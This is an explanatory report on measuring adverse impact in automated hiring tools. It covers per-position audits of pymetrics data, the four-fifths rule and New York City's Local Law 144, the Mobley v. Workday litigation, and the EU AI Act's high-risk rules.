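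The results changed when the researchers examined each position separately. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Chance probably doesn't explain these findings, because the researchers corrected for the number of positions tested and found adverse impact against white applicants in only 0.5%. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions as often as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

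Opposite results in different jobs can cancel out when an auditor combines them, as with the gender gaps in résumé audits. Even merging similar jobs into occupation groups hid the problem in every group except architecture and engineering.

Adverse impact doesn't prove that the tool treated equally suitable people differently, and the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the study probably missed some affected positions. As with the lending platform, a name-swapping audit would have found nothing, because the tool scored only how people played.

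The company also tried to remove bias from every model before use. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained with limits on adverse impact. Such limits can apply only to the training data, and the people who later apply for a particular job may differ from the people in that data. Even a test designed for the right task, with the right legal measure, may therefore not predict results for real applicants.

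When one supplier's tool screens applicants for many jobs, it can also reject the same people from all of them. Among people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than if its decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions. The researchers found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues' audit of large employers. Companies that build their screeners on the same language model could create a similar pattern, but the researchers didn't test that.

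### What American law measures

Most audits of language models report the callback gap, but the same gap can produce very different impact ratios. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.98 if the selection rates are 92% and 90%, but 0.78 if they are 9% and 7%. In audits of human hiring, the 2.1-point racial gap that Kline and colleagues found corresponds to a ratio of about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, while Bertrand and Mullainathan's 3.2-point gap gives 0.67, which fails. A small gap in an audit where the model approves half of all applicants could therefore become a legal problem for an employer who accepts one in twenty.

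Low ratios can also arise by chance, especially with many groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated that random noise alone makes the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups about 2.25 times the expected difference between two groups. They had mistaken this for substantial bias in an earlier draft. In their corrected analysis of four models, they found only a small effect in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest.

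*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses the data from Wilson and Caliskan's audit of embedding models. It compares the lowest and highest selection rates among all the groups and finds harm in about 54% to 57% of screening scenarios. The ratio between those rates isn't enough to show how many of the results reflect consistent discrimination.

Federal guidelines apply the ratio to each job, so the ratio measures the results of a deployed selection process, whatever software the employer uses. But President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Private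 lawsuits can still use it.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit. The audit examines the tool's results rather than its answers to general questions about fairness. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a supplier pool data from several employers and doesn't require separate impact ratios for each position. A tool could therefore pass the audit and still have adverse impact at an individual employer.

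For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This is a poor guide for an employer who interviews only the top 1%. Two groups could have equal shares above the median while one group got all the interviews.

### The Workday case

The most closely watched American lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company that supplies recruitment software to many employers. According to HR Dive (2026), Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time, often immediately or in the middle of the night. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The case concerns automated screening in general, and his applications go back to 2017, so it isn't specifically about language models.

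Workday says that the claims are false and that its customers control their own hiring. The court has accepted that the company could still be liable. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday doesn't count as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it can count as its customers' agent if they handed it the task of rejecting and advancing applicants. The software's role in hiring therefore matters more to liability than the kind of model it uses.

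On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026), report that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Applicants outside California can use the state's law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools there. The judge also allowed a claim that the software used signs such as medical leave to screen out people with health problems. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

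The age claims have gone furthest. In 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join. Workday argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let the company appeal this point before the case continues.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the way experts group the applications could affect the answer. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) notes that courts may treat a screening system as one policy even when employers use it differently. That helps applicants sue together, but the pymetrics data show that combining many jobs can hide adverse impact.

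The plaintiffs also won't have Workday's own bias-testing data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (2026). A company can therefore test its deployed system thoroughly without applicants seeing the results.

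### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. A system that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is normally high-risk, as is one that assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. General-purpose models have separate rules. The same model can therefore fall outside the high-risk category as a chat assistant, then become part of a high-risk system when a company builds it into a résumé screener.

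The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works in practice. These duties apply to the system as supplied and used, so suppliers and employers can't meet them by showing that the underlying model does well in chat. The Act also doesn't set a single pass mark like the four-fifths rule.

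The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so employers need to check the amended timetable.
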